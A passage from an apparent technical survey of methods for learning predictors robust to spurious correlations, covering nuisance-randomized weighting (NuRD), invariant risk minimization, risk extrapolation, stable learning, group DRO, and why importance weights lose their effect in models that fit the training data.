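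The conditional penalty is also valid in theory. Makar and colleagues suggest it did worse because it splits each small training batch by label as well as by nuisance, leaving few examples for each estimate. In a separate experiment with birds on land and water backgrounds, the MMD penalty improved accuracy even when bird and background were already independent in training, which is consistent with the bound on sampling error.

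To choose the penalty's strength, they discarded every model whose MMD on held-out data differed significantly from zero, then took the most accurate of the rest. Choosing by accuracy alone gave less robust models, because a network can reach independence on its training examples without reaching it on new ones.

### The experiments of Puli and colleagues

Puli and colleagues compared NuRD with ERM on four tasks. The first is a two-class version of the Gaussian example. Colored-MNIST consists of handwritten zeros and ones in red or green, where the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 90%. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the nuisance is the image border. The X-ray task combines images from two hospital collections, with 90% of the pneumonia cases coming from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. Its nuisance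 is the area outside the lungs.

In the three image tasks, the link between label and nuisance is reversed in the test data. All accuracies are percentages averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | Training examples | Test examples | ERM | NuRD with weights | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, two classes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 39 | 58 | 62 (sum of the inputs) |
| Colored-MNIST | 4,851 | 4,945 | 10 | 75 | 75 (best possible without colour) |
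| Waterbirds | 3,510 | 400 | 66 | 83 | 90 (trained on balanced data) |
| Chest X-rays | 12,446 | 400 | 37 | 61 | 50 (chance) |

NuRD removed the whole effect of the colour on Colored-MNIST and about 70% of the gap on Waterbirds. On the X-rays, it raised accuracy after the reversal from clearly worse than chance to somewhat better, at 61%. Accuracy on data like the training set was 75%, so the predictor still depended on the hospital. Scanners alter the whole image, and the outer area captures only part of that change. Puli and colleagues state that the accuracy is too low for clinical use.

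These results do not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the penalty. Puli and colleagues report runs with λ = 1 and λ = 5, but none with λ = 0, which would be weighting alone. At λ = 5, some runs ended close to 50% accuracy. Even without the runs that had clearly failed, the average accuracy on Waterbirds was 76%, lower than at λ = 1.

In the Gaussian task, even with perfect weights and unlimited data, the best predictor on the weighted data would be about 46% accurate on the test distribution. This calculation treats the distribution of z as normal, which is very nearly true. Weighting alone would therefore do worse than chance, and the 58% that NuRD achieved depends on the penalty. In the image tasks, the network can compute the colour or the border from the image, so correct weights would be enough in very large samples. Any benefit of the penalty there would have to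 come from limited data, imperfect weights or the way the network trains.

Using the border to compute the weights works better than cropping it out of the images. ERM trained on only the centre of the images scored 65% on Waterbirds and 39% on the X-rays, about the same as ERM trained on whole images, because the centre also contains background and traces of the scanner. Doubling the width of the border used for the weights lowered the Waterbirds score only from 83% to 81%.

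The variant of NuRD that generates new images instead of weighting existing ones reached 68% on Colored-MNIST and 41% on the X-rays. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones.

### When nobody has recorded the nuisance

If the training data contain no record of the nuisance, a corrupted input can replace it when calculating the weights, as described earlier. Puli, Joshi and colleagues tested four ways of corrupting images: shuffling small patches, masking the centre, removing low frequencies (the broad shapes), and blacking out the brightest pixels. For comparison, they also tested random cropping and added noise, which are standard alterations not designed for this purpose.

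The table gives test accuracy in percent on Waterbirds and on X-rays of enlarged hearts, again with the link between label and nuisance reversed. The known nuisance was a label for the background type in Waterbirds and the identity of the hospital in the X-rays.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Known nuisance | 87.2 | 81.7 |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9 | 77.0 |
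| Masked centre | 86.9 | 78.7 |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Brightest pixels removed | 86.9 | 71.0 |
| Added noise | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| Random crop | 73.7 | 59.9 |
| No weights (ERM) | 68.0 | 65.3 |

With corrupted inputs, they trained the final predictor by weighted ERM without an independence penalty, reasoning that the conditional mutual information is already zero. The 86.9% on Waterbirds therefore comes from weights alone, and it supports the view that weights can be enough when the image reveals the nuisance. It is not directly comparable with the 83% from the earlier experiment because that experiment used a different nuisance.

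Random cropping did worse than ERM on the heart images. A crop often leaves the heart visible, so the model that produces the weights can predict the label from the heart. The weights then also weaken the link between heart and label. Without a record of the nuisance, nobody can directly measure how much stable information a corruption leaves in place. Added noise did almost as well as removing low frequencies on Waterbirds, so good results there do not require a carefully chosen corruption.

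The same idea works for text. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Models often rely on how many words the two sentences share. Shuffling short runs of words destroys much of the meaning but keeps the shared words. Puli, Joshi and colleagues used the shuffled text in a method that gives less weight to examples a shortcut already predicts well. On HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts, accuracy rose from 63.6% with ERM to 68.4%, close to the 69.3% achieved when the shortcuts were known. Deleting the premise instead gave only 65.2%, probably because it also removes the word overlap, so the weights cannot correct for it.

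Corrupted inputs can also improve methods that treat an ordinary model's mistakes as a sign of the nuisance. Just Train Twice trains a model by ERM, gives more weight to the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. This works only if the mistakes come from relying on the nuisance. When Puli, Joshi and colleagues instead trained the first model on images with shuffled patches, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds images rose from 86.5% to 89.0%. The method still needed group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training.

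*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* edits the text when the model is used instead of during training. For example, a language model rewrites a biography with the names and pronouns of a different gender and leaves the rest unchanged. The method requires a known nuisance with a known list of values, and an editor that finds every trace of the nuisance. If the biography mentions a women's college and the editor changes only the pronouns, the text still reveals the person's gender.

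## Using several training environments, and weights that decorrelate features

The weights p(y)/p(y | z) require a record of the nuisance z, or a corrupted input that can replace it. Without either, information about how the data were collected can help. If photographs come from several countries, or X-rays from several hospitals, each country or hospital is a separate environment, and a relationship that differs between environments is probably spurious. Another approach, stable learning, needs only one training set and weights the examples so that the features are independent of each other.

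### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. Given all the direct causes of a label, the distribution of the label stays the same when other variables change, as long as nothing interferes with the label itself. In the linear case, this means that one equation holds in every environment:

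y = (weighted sum of the direct causes) + noise

with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution. The method searches for inputs that behave this way:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether one such equation fits all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every reported input is a true cause. This guarantee doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of gene YMR321C varies more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty subset fails the test. Given the activity of gene YPL273W, no significant difference remains, so the subset containing only YPL273W passes.

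The guarantee covers false discoveries but not missed ones. In the cow and penguin family, the share of cows is the same in every environment, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no predictors, even though the animal's shape is a stable one. The search also slows down as inputs are added, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The method also needs inputs that are meaningful variables, which pixels are not.

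### The invariant risk minimization penalty

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn a representation Φ(x) instead of choosing among given inputs. They look for a representation such that the same classifier w on top of it is the best one in every environment. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the best classifier based on the background differs between the two, while the best classifier based on the shape does not. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

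minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimize R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes this very hard to solve. The practical version treats the whole network as one predictor f and checks only whether multiplying its output by a constant would lower the loss:

minimize Σ [ R_e(f) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

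For squared loss, the derivative is 2 · (average of f · (f − y) in environment e).

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chain of three variables, where x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

x₁ ~ N(0, v), y = x₁ + N(0, v), x₂ = y + N(0, 1)

The variance v is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. For a linear predictor f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the average of f · (f − y) is

v · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

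This can be zero for two different values of v only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Of these solutions, a = 1 has the lower loss, so a strong penalty leads to the invariant predictor f = x₁. ERM on the pooled data gives about 0.06·x₁ + 0.94·x₂. Its squared error is below 1 in both environments, while the invariant predictor's is 10 in one and 20 in the other. But if a new environment fixes x₂ at one million, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000.

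### Mixtures of environments and risk extrapolation

A simpler idea is to give each environment a weight. But if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the weighted loss is the loss on a mixture of the training environments. In the chain example, least squares on any such mixture gives x₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss, has the same limitation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some non-negatively weighted average of the environments' losses.

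Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, therefore allow negative weights. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), is easiest to follow on the version of Colored-MNIST that Arjovsky and colleagues built. The label says whether a digit is below 5, but 25% of the labels are flipped, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Non-negative weights can produce any match rate between 80% and 90%. With a weight of 4 on the first environment and −3 on the second, the rate is

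4 × 80% − 3 × 90% = 50%

The two environments differ only in the link between colour and label, so this combination is exactly the nuisance-randomized distribution, even though nobody recorded the colour. Weights of 8 and −7 reproduce the test environment. Beyond 9 and −8, some implied probabilities are negative.

Negative weights are expensive. If each environment has n examples, weights of 4 and −3 give an effective sample size of n²/(16n + 9n) = n/25, or 2% of the data. Minimizing this combination directly would also reward a model for mistakes in the second environment. Krueger and colleagues avoid that by minimizing the worst combination in which no weight is below −k. For two environments, this equals

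(higher loss) + k · (higher loss − lower loss)

so the negative weight always goes to the environment with the lower loss. A rule based on colour has error rates of 20% and 10%, which gives 0.20 + 0.10k. A rule based on the digit has an error rate of 25% in both, which gives 0.25. At k = 0 the objective is that of group DRO, and the colour rule wins. Above k = 0.5, the digit rule wins.

Krueger and colleagues found a variant called V-REx simpler and more stable. It minimizes the sum of the environments' losses plus a constant times the variance of those losses. The table shows accuracy in percent on Colored-MNIST.

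| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM and V-REx come close to the 75% possible without using colour. But Krueger and colleagues note that some of the results in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test environment. When they chose settings using only the training environments, on a version of the task in the DomainBed benchmark suite, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%.

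REx also assumes that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment. In the chain example, the invariant predictor's squared errors are 10 and 20, while ERM's are nearly equal, so V-REx penalizes the invariant predictor more. Krueger and colleagues found that REx did poorly and IRM did well on similar tasks with unequal noise.

### How many environments are needed

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified", because training covers only some of the environments and provides finitely many examples from each. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) isolate the effect of having too few environments by assuming unlimited data from each one. In their model, the input is a function of invariant features and environmental features. The label determines the average of the invariant features in the same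 way in every environment, but how it determines the average of the environmental features varies between environments.

If that function is linear, IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. Suppose two background features average 2 and 1 for cows in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. The averages for penguins have the opposite signs, and each feature has a noise variance of 1. Each feature's relationship with the label changes between environments, but the sum of the two averages 3 for cows in both, so a classifier based on the sum satisfies the IRM constraint and is 98% accurate. If we add a third environment where both features average 2 for cows, the sum averages 4 there, and no combination of the two features satisfies the constraint.

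With 100 environmental features, IRM would therefore need at least 101 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with fewer environments, some predictor that relies on environmental features meets the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on IRM's objective. Arjovsky and colleagues observed that two environments were often enough in their experiments, which is consistent with the theorem because Colored-MNIST has only one spurious feature, the colour.

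If the function is non-linear, adding environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features alone.
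3. Outside them, predict from all the features, as ERM would.

In high dimensions, hardly any training examples fall outside the balls, so the penalty is close to zero. With 100 environmental features and balls whose squared radius is twice the average squared distance from the centre, at most about one training example in 270,000 falls outside. But in a sufficiently different test environment, nearly all examples lie outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the link between environmental features and label reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of those examples.

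The theorem shows that the penalty cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to REx and similar methods. They conclude that these methods work only when the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments, and that ERM or group DRO should do just as well in that case.

### Bad predictors with zero penalty

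The practical penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. In an example where the two animals are coded as +1 and −1, the shape matches the animal 90% of the time. The background matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, independently of whether the shape does. One possible predictor takes its sign from the shape and has a size of 0.956 if the background agrees with the shape and 0.294 if it does not. No rescaling improves this predictor in either environment, so its penalty is zero even though it uses the background. Its squared errors in the two environments are 0.30 and 0.24, lower than the 0.36 of the best predictor based on shape alone, so IRM would choose it. If the background matches the animal only 10% of the time, the predictor's error rises to 0.76.

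*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of this kind on simple problems, including cases where IRM generalizes worse than ERM. It also finds that IRM is fragile when the data are a finite sample. For example, sampling noise inflates the penalty because the penalty squares an average. Arjovsky and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches.

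A model that fits every training example perfectly makes the penalty zero, whatever features it uses. For squared loss, the penalty in each environment is

4 · (average of f · (f − y))²

and if f = y on every training example, each term in the average is zero. The original constraint holds too, because no classifier can have a loss below zero. V-REx fails in the same way, because losses that are all zero have no variance. With log loss the penalty does not reach zero exactly, but it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct training labels. A network that memorizes the border of every photograph would therefore pass both tests.

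The penalty can also fail when the inputs from different environments do not overlap. Suppose each environment has its own camera, and the network can detect which camera took a picture. It can then learn a separate rule for each camera, and predict "cow" for grass with a probability of 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. If these predictions match the actual share of cows in each environment, no classifier on top of them could do better. ERM learns the same predictions given enough data, so its solution meets the IRM constraint and has the lowest loss, and the two methods coincide.

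REx can still detect the problem in principle, because the two rules have different error rates. Krueger and colleagues tested this by making the training environments of Colored-MNIST also differ in their classes, digits or shades of colour. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of overlap. With little overlap, IRM never did better than chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of difference.

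### Later variants and tests

According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Ahuja and colleagues (2021) later addressed the problem of perfect fits by adding an information bottleneck to IRM, which limits how much information the representation keeps. If the shape determines the animal exactly, a representation with shape and background and one with shape alone both fit every environment, and the bottleneck favours shape alone. The bottleneck does not help in this way if the background also fits every training example and is simpler than the shape.

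*DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma in which the bottleneck version was consistently calibrated across data sources, meaning its predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. It also cites a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, in which the original IRM improved little on ERM, and notes that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

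*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to shortcuts in text classification and identifies the crucial assumption, which is that the spurious correlations vary from one training environment to another. For example, data from two hospitals with the same bias provide no more evidence against that bias than data from one.

### Stable learning: making all features independent

Stable learning uses only one training set. Puli, Joshi and colleagues proved that this cannot work for every family of distributions without further knowledge. Stable learning adds the assumption of covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs may change in unknown ways.

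In large samples, only a misspecified model then needs weights. Such a model may use an irrelevant feature to make up for what it cannot represent. For example, if the label depends on a curved function of s, and v happens to follow that curve in the training data, a linear model will use v. Without a record of the nuisance, nobody knows which correlations matter, so the examples are weighted to make all the features independent of each other.

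Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, describe two ways to find the weights. A method by Kuang and colleagues minimizes

Σ (weighted covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ)²

over all pairs of different features. This removes linear correlation but not every kind of dependence. A method by Shen and colleagues aims for full independence, using the density ratio

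w(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_d) / p(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

One can estimate it by shuffling each feature separately across the examples and training a classifier to distinguish the shuffled data from the original. Both methods then fit a linear model by weighted least squares.

Xu and colleagues explain why this selects stable features. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features S that predicts the average label as well as all the features together. Suppose xᵢ is not in S. In the weighted data, xᵢ has mean zero and is independent of every other feature, so

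average of xᵢ · y = average of xᵢ · (expected label given S) = (average of xᵢ) · (average label) = 0

Since xᵢ is also uncorrelated with the other features, its coefficient is zero. This holds for any weights that make the features independent, even if the true relationship is not linear. For a feature that is in S, however, Xu and colleagues prove only that some choice of weights gives it a non-zero coefficient. For example, if y = x² and the weighted distribution of x is symmetric around zero, the coefficient of x is zero even though x determines y.

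These results require exact weights, unlimited data and a training distribution in which every combination of feature values can occur. They also cover only regression and two-class problems. In simulations with ten features, five of them stable, and 10,000 examples, both methods selected the stable features better than eight standard selection methods. The covariance method failed when the label depended on the features in a complex way and the spurious correlation was strong. The final predictor in these tests was a neural network trained on the five selected features, so the weights were used only to select those features.

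If the shape is only 85% reliable, the cow and penguin problem violates the covariate shift assumption. The background then provides information about the animal that the shape does not, so it belongs to the minimal stable variable set. Weights that depend only on the inputs cannot change this. Even after they make shape and background independent, the background rule is right 80% of the time and the shape rule only 68%. The nuisance weights p(y)/p(y | z) avoid this problem because they depend on the label. Decorrelation would work here only if the shape always identified the animal correctly.

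Decorrelating every feature can also greatly reduce the effective sample size. With one pair of balanced two-valued features that agree 90% of the time, as with the cows and penguins, the effective sample size is 36% of the actual one. With five such pairs, independent of each other, it is 0.36⁵, or 0.6%, so 10,000 examples are equivalent to about 60. With ten pairs, they are equivalent to less than one. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the density ratio has an infinite mean square. A narrower target distribution can keep the weights smaller, but it gives little weight to the outer part of the training data. In the error bound of Xu and colleagues, the part due to sampling grows in proportion to the largest weight.

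Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, adapt the idea to neural networks in a method called StableNet. Here the features are the outputs of a hidden layer. To capture more than linear correlation, StableNet passes each feature through several random functions of the form √2 · cos(ωx + φ), typically five, and measures the covariances between the results. Training alternates between two steps:

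1. Hold the weights fixed and update the network to lower the weighted loss.
2. Hold the network fixed and choose non-negative weights that minimize the squared covariances, summed over all pairs of features.

Computing the sample weights for the whole dataset at once would take too much memory, so StableNet combines each batch with a few saved sets of features and weights, which it updates as running averages. The trained network makes predictions without sample weights.

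Zhang and colleagues report that StableNet outperformed earlier methods on several image benchmarks. The theory of Xu and colleagues does not cover StableNet, because its features change during training. A layer with 512 features has 130,816 pairs, far more than the number of weights in a batch, so the weights can generally make the features only approximately independent. Decorrelation also cannot separate the animal from its background when a single feature mixes the two.

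## Why flexible models can ignore the weights

Suppose we fit a single constant to two labels, 1 and −1, by minimizing the weighted squared loss. With weights of 5 and 1, the best constant is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With equal weights, it is 0. No constant matches both labels, so some error remains, and the weights determine how much of it falls on each example.

A more flexible model may have no error left to divide. Take a linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples:

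x = (1, 1, 0), y = 1

x = (1, 0, 1), y = −1

Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, ends at (0, 1, −1) for any positive weights if the steps are small enough. Other parameters also fit both examples perfectly, such as (1, 0, −2). But every step adds multiples of the two training inputs, and the weights change only the size of those multiples. The parameters therefore always have the form a · (1, 1, 0) + b · (1, 0, 1), and the only perfect fit of that form has a = 1 and b = −1. A training procedure's preference for one solution among the many that fit the data is called its implicit bias.

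The weights do affect the path that training takes. With weights of 5 and 1, the first step makes the coefficients a multiple of (4, 5, −1), which gives a positive prediction for both examples. The error on the heavily weighted example then shrinks quickly, and later steps mostly reduce the error on the other example.

Something similar applies to any interpolating model, meaning one flexible enough to fit every training example and trained until it does. If no loss is negative, a weighted average with positive weights is zero only when every loss is zero, so all positive weights have the same set of perfect solutions. The importance-weighting identity is still true, but it concerns a predictor chosen without looking at the sample. An interpolating model is chosen to fit the sample, so its weighted training loss is zero however badly it does on the target.

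### Class weights in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like the three-parameter model. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, using 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated every setting with nine random initializations. Early in training, a higher weight on dogs made the network label more test images as dogs. The effect then faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images labelled "dog". The same happened on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes.

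The networks also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of the models that had the same weights but different random initializations. These figures show that the weights had little effect. They don't show that the weights mattered less than the initialization, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine initializations before comparing weightings, which removed much of the random variation.

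The weights still had almost no effect on the network's final predictions when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. They flipped the labels because the weights might otherwise have had nothing to correct. A picture of a cat shows a cat whatever the class frequencies are, and a correct model doesn't need weights in large samples. With the flipped labels, no classifier could be right about every new label, but the network could still fit the finite training set, wrong labels included.

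The effect of the weights starts to fade well after the network has reached perfect accuracy on the training set, and it takes longer to fade when the weights are more extreme. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the predictions of models trained with the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Models are usually trained on such a task for three or four epochs, so in ordinary use the weights would still have an effect.

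An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, also preserved part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of an L2 penalty has no obvious connection with the target distribution, so it is unclear how to choose it to get the intended weighting.

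*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo and Truong, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with 500 epochs, three random seeds and weights from 128:1 to 1:128. By about epoch 230, the models labelled half of the test images as dogs, whatever the weights. An L2 penalty again restored some of the weights' effect, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class was more common than the other, by a factor of up to 16, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty.

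They also trained two models on the same artificial data, two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. Logistic regression, which can only separate points with a straight line, still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the crescents completely under every weighting, and its final predictions did not depend on the weights. A further experiment on covariate shift gives little evidence about weighting, because even the network trained without any shift was about 50% accurate, no better than chance.

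Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early effect with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has several large classes and several small ones, and it takes longer to learn to tell the small ones apart because they have fewer examples. If the large classes are ten times the size of the small ones, this takes √10, or about 3.2, times as long as it does for the large classes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class frequency make the two times equal, but the model ends up with the same outputs with or without these weights.

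A small network trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. Without weights, it could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 but the two small ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70.

### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the model's output multiplied by the label, 1 or −1, and is positive when the prediction is right. With this loss, no finite parameters are optimal on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without error. If a linear model gets every example right, doubling its parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The parameters therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction, which determines the predicted labels, can converge.

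*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that for linear models this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the linear separator whose smallest distance to any training point is largest. When the margins are large, an example with margin m contributes to each step roughly in proportion to exp(−m). Examples with larger margins soon contribute almost nothing, so the points closest to the boundary determine its direction.

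An example with weight 5 has the same effect on the loss as five copies of it. Copies lie in the same place, so they do not change which separator has the largest margin. For weights that are not whole numbers, one can write

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 5, or about 1.6, which is a large change when margins are around 2 but a very small one when they are around 100.

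A case with two points shows how slowly the effect disappears. Put a positive example with weight 5 at x = 1 and a negative example with weight 1 at x = −1, and train a line with a slope and an intercept, both starting at zero. With the exponential loss exp(−m), which behaves like logistic loss at large margins, and very small steps, the two margins after training time t are log(1 + 10t) and log(1 + 2t). Here t is the number of steps multiplied by their size. The boundary between the two predicted classes then lies at these points:

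| Training time t | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −0.37 |
| 100 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | −0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.05 |

The maximum-margin boundary is at 0, halfway between the points. The weights initially push the boundary most of the way towards the negative example. It then moves back towards 0, but has not quite reached it after a million units of time.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for any weights between 1/M and M. The distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

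(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin and t is the number of steps. D measures how far the weights are from a particular set of values that is concentrated on the points nearest the boundary. Weights close to these values can speed up training, but no choice of weights changes the limit.

The weights do matter if the data are not separable. Xu, Ye and Ruan split the training set into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it cannot. On the inseparable part, the parameters approach a finite solution that depends on the weights, as the constant did in the opening example. This explains why the weights had a lasting effect on logistic regression trained on the two crescents but not on the neural network trained on the same data.

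Their result is weaker for neural networks. It covers networks without intercept terms in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If such a network can separate the data and has a very weak penalty on the size of its parameters, the optimal solution has the largest possible margin, however the training examples are weighted. However, several different networks may have that margin. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which studies weighted classifiers for choosing medical treatments, notes in a related theorem that the weights may still affect which of these networks training reaches.

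### Group DRO: weights that follow the losses

If fixed weights lose their effect because the heavily weighted examples soon have a low loss, one could try to keep adjusting them. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this for known groups. Its aim is to minimize the highest average loss of any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train such models by alternating between two updates:

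1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ν · loss), where the loss is the group's current loss and ν is a small positive number, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, using the loss weighted by the new group weights.

In practice, both updates use single examples or small batches. If ν is 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 1.2 while another's stays at 0.2, the first group's weight grows relative to the second's by about 1% per step, or a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the parameters, the highest group loss approaches its lowest achievable value, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps.

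When the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, although nobody knows these weights in advance. When the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. Group DRO finds a solution with a loss of at most 0.6 on each point, while minimizing the loss under any fixed weighting leads to a solution with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

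This advantage exists only when groups conflict. A model with zero loss on every example also has zero loss on every group, so it is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained large networks with each method, using standard settings, until the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities; the label is blond or dark hair, and the nuisance is gender. MultiNLI is a language inference task in which negation words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

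| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |

Group DRO brought practically no benefit on CelebA and MultiNLI, and the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly overall. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was 17 points better, so two networks can evidently differ even when both, as here, have fitted the whole training set.

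### Theorems on generalized reweighting

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training. It defines generalized reweighting as any method that, at each training step, gives every example a weight and updates the model to reduce the weighted average loss. Importance weighting, group DRO and ERM are all special cases.

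For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues' result on linear models follows the reasoning of the opening example. Suppose there are more parameters than examples, and no training input is a combination of the others. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the current weights are. From a given starting point, these steps can reach only one perfect fit. If the training loss tends to zero, the parameters must converge to that fit, even if the weights never converge. They also prove that the loss does tend to zero if every example's weight approaches a positive value and the steps are small enough.

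One test of this used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameter values.

The extension to neural networks assumes that the hidden layers are very wide. Each parameter of such a network then hardly moves during training, so a linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ describes the network well:

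f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f₀(x)

Here f₀ is the untrained network, and ∇f₀(x) lists how sensitive its output is to each parameter. The approximation is a linear model with ∇f₀(x) as its input, so the earlier argument applies. The harder part of the proof is showing that the approximation holds throughout training, even while the weights change. If the weights approach positive values, the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks on any new input end up within a constant times d^(−1/4) of each other, where d is the network width. Halving this bound takes a network 16 times as wide.

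Zhai and colleagues prove that under logistic loss without regularization, a linear model's direction tends to the maximum-margin direction if the weights approach positive values, just as it does when the weights are fixed. They can't extend this to neural networks because the parameters grow without limit under logistic loss, so a network eventually moves too far from its starting point for the linear approximation to hold.

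### How much regularization it takes

Regularization makes the solution depend on the weights again. Zhai and colleagues add the penalty (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖², an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting point. In the example with three parameters, weights of 5/6 and 1/6 (the same 5:1 ratio, scaled to add up to 1) and half the squared error as the loss give these predictions:

| Penalty strength μ | Prediction where y = 1 | Prediction where y = −1 |
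|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

At μ = 1, the model trades accuracy on the lightly weighted example for a better fit to the other one. At μ = 0.01, it fits both almost perfectly, so the weights hardly matter.

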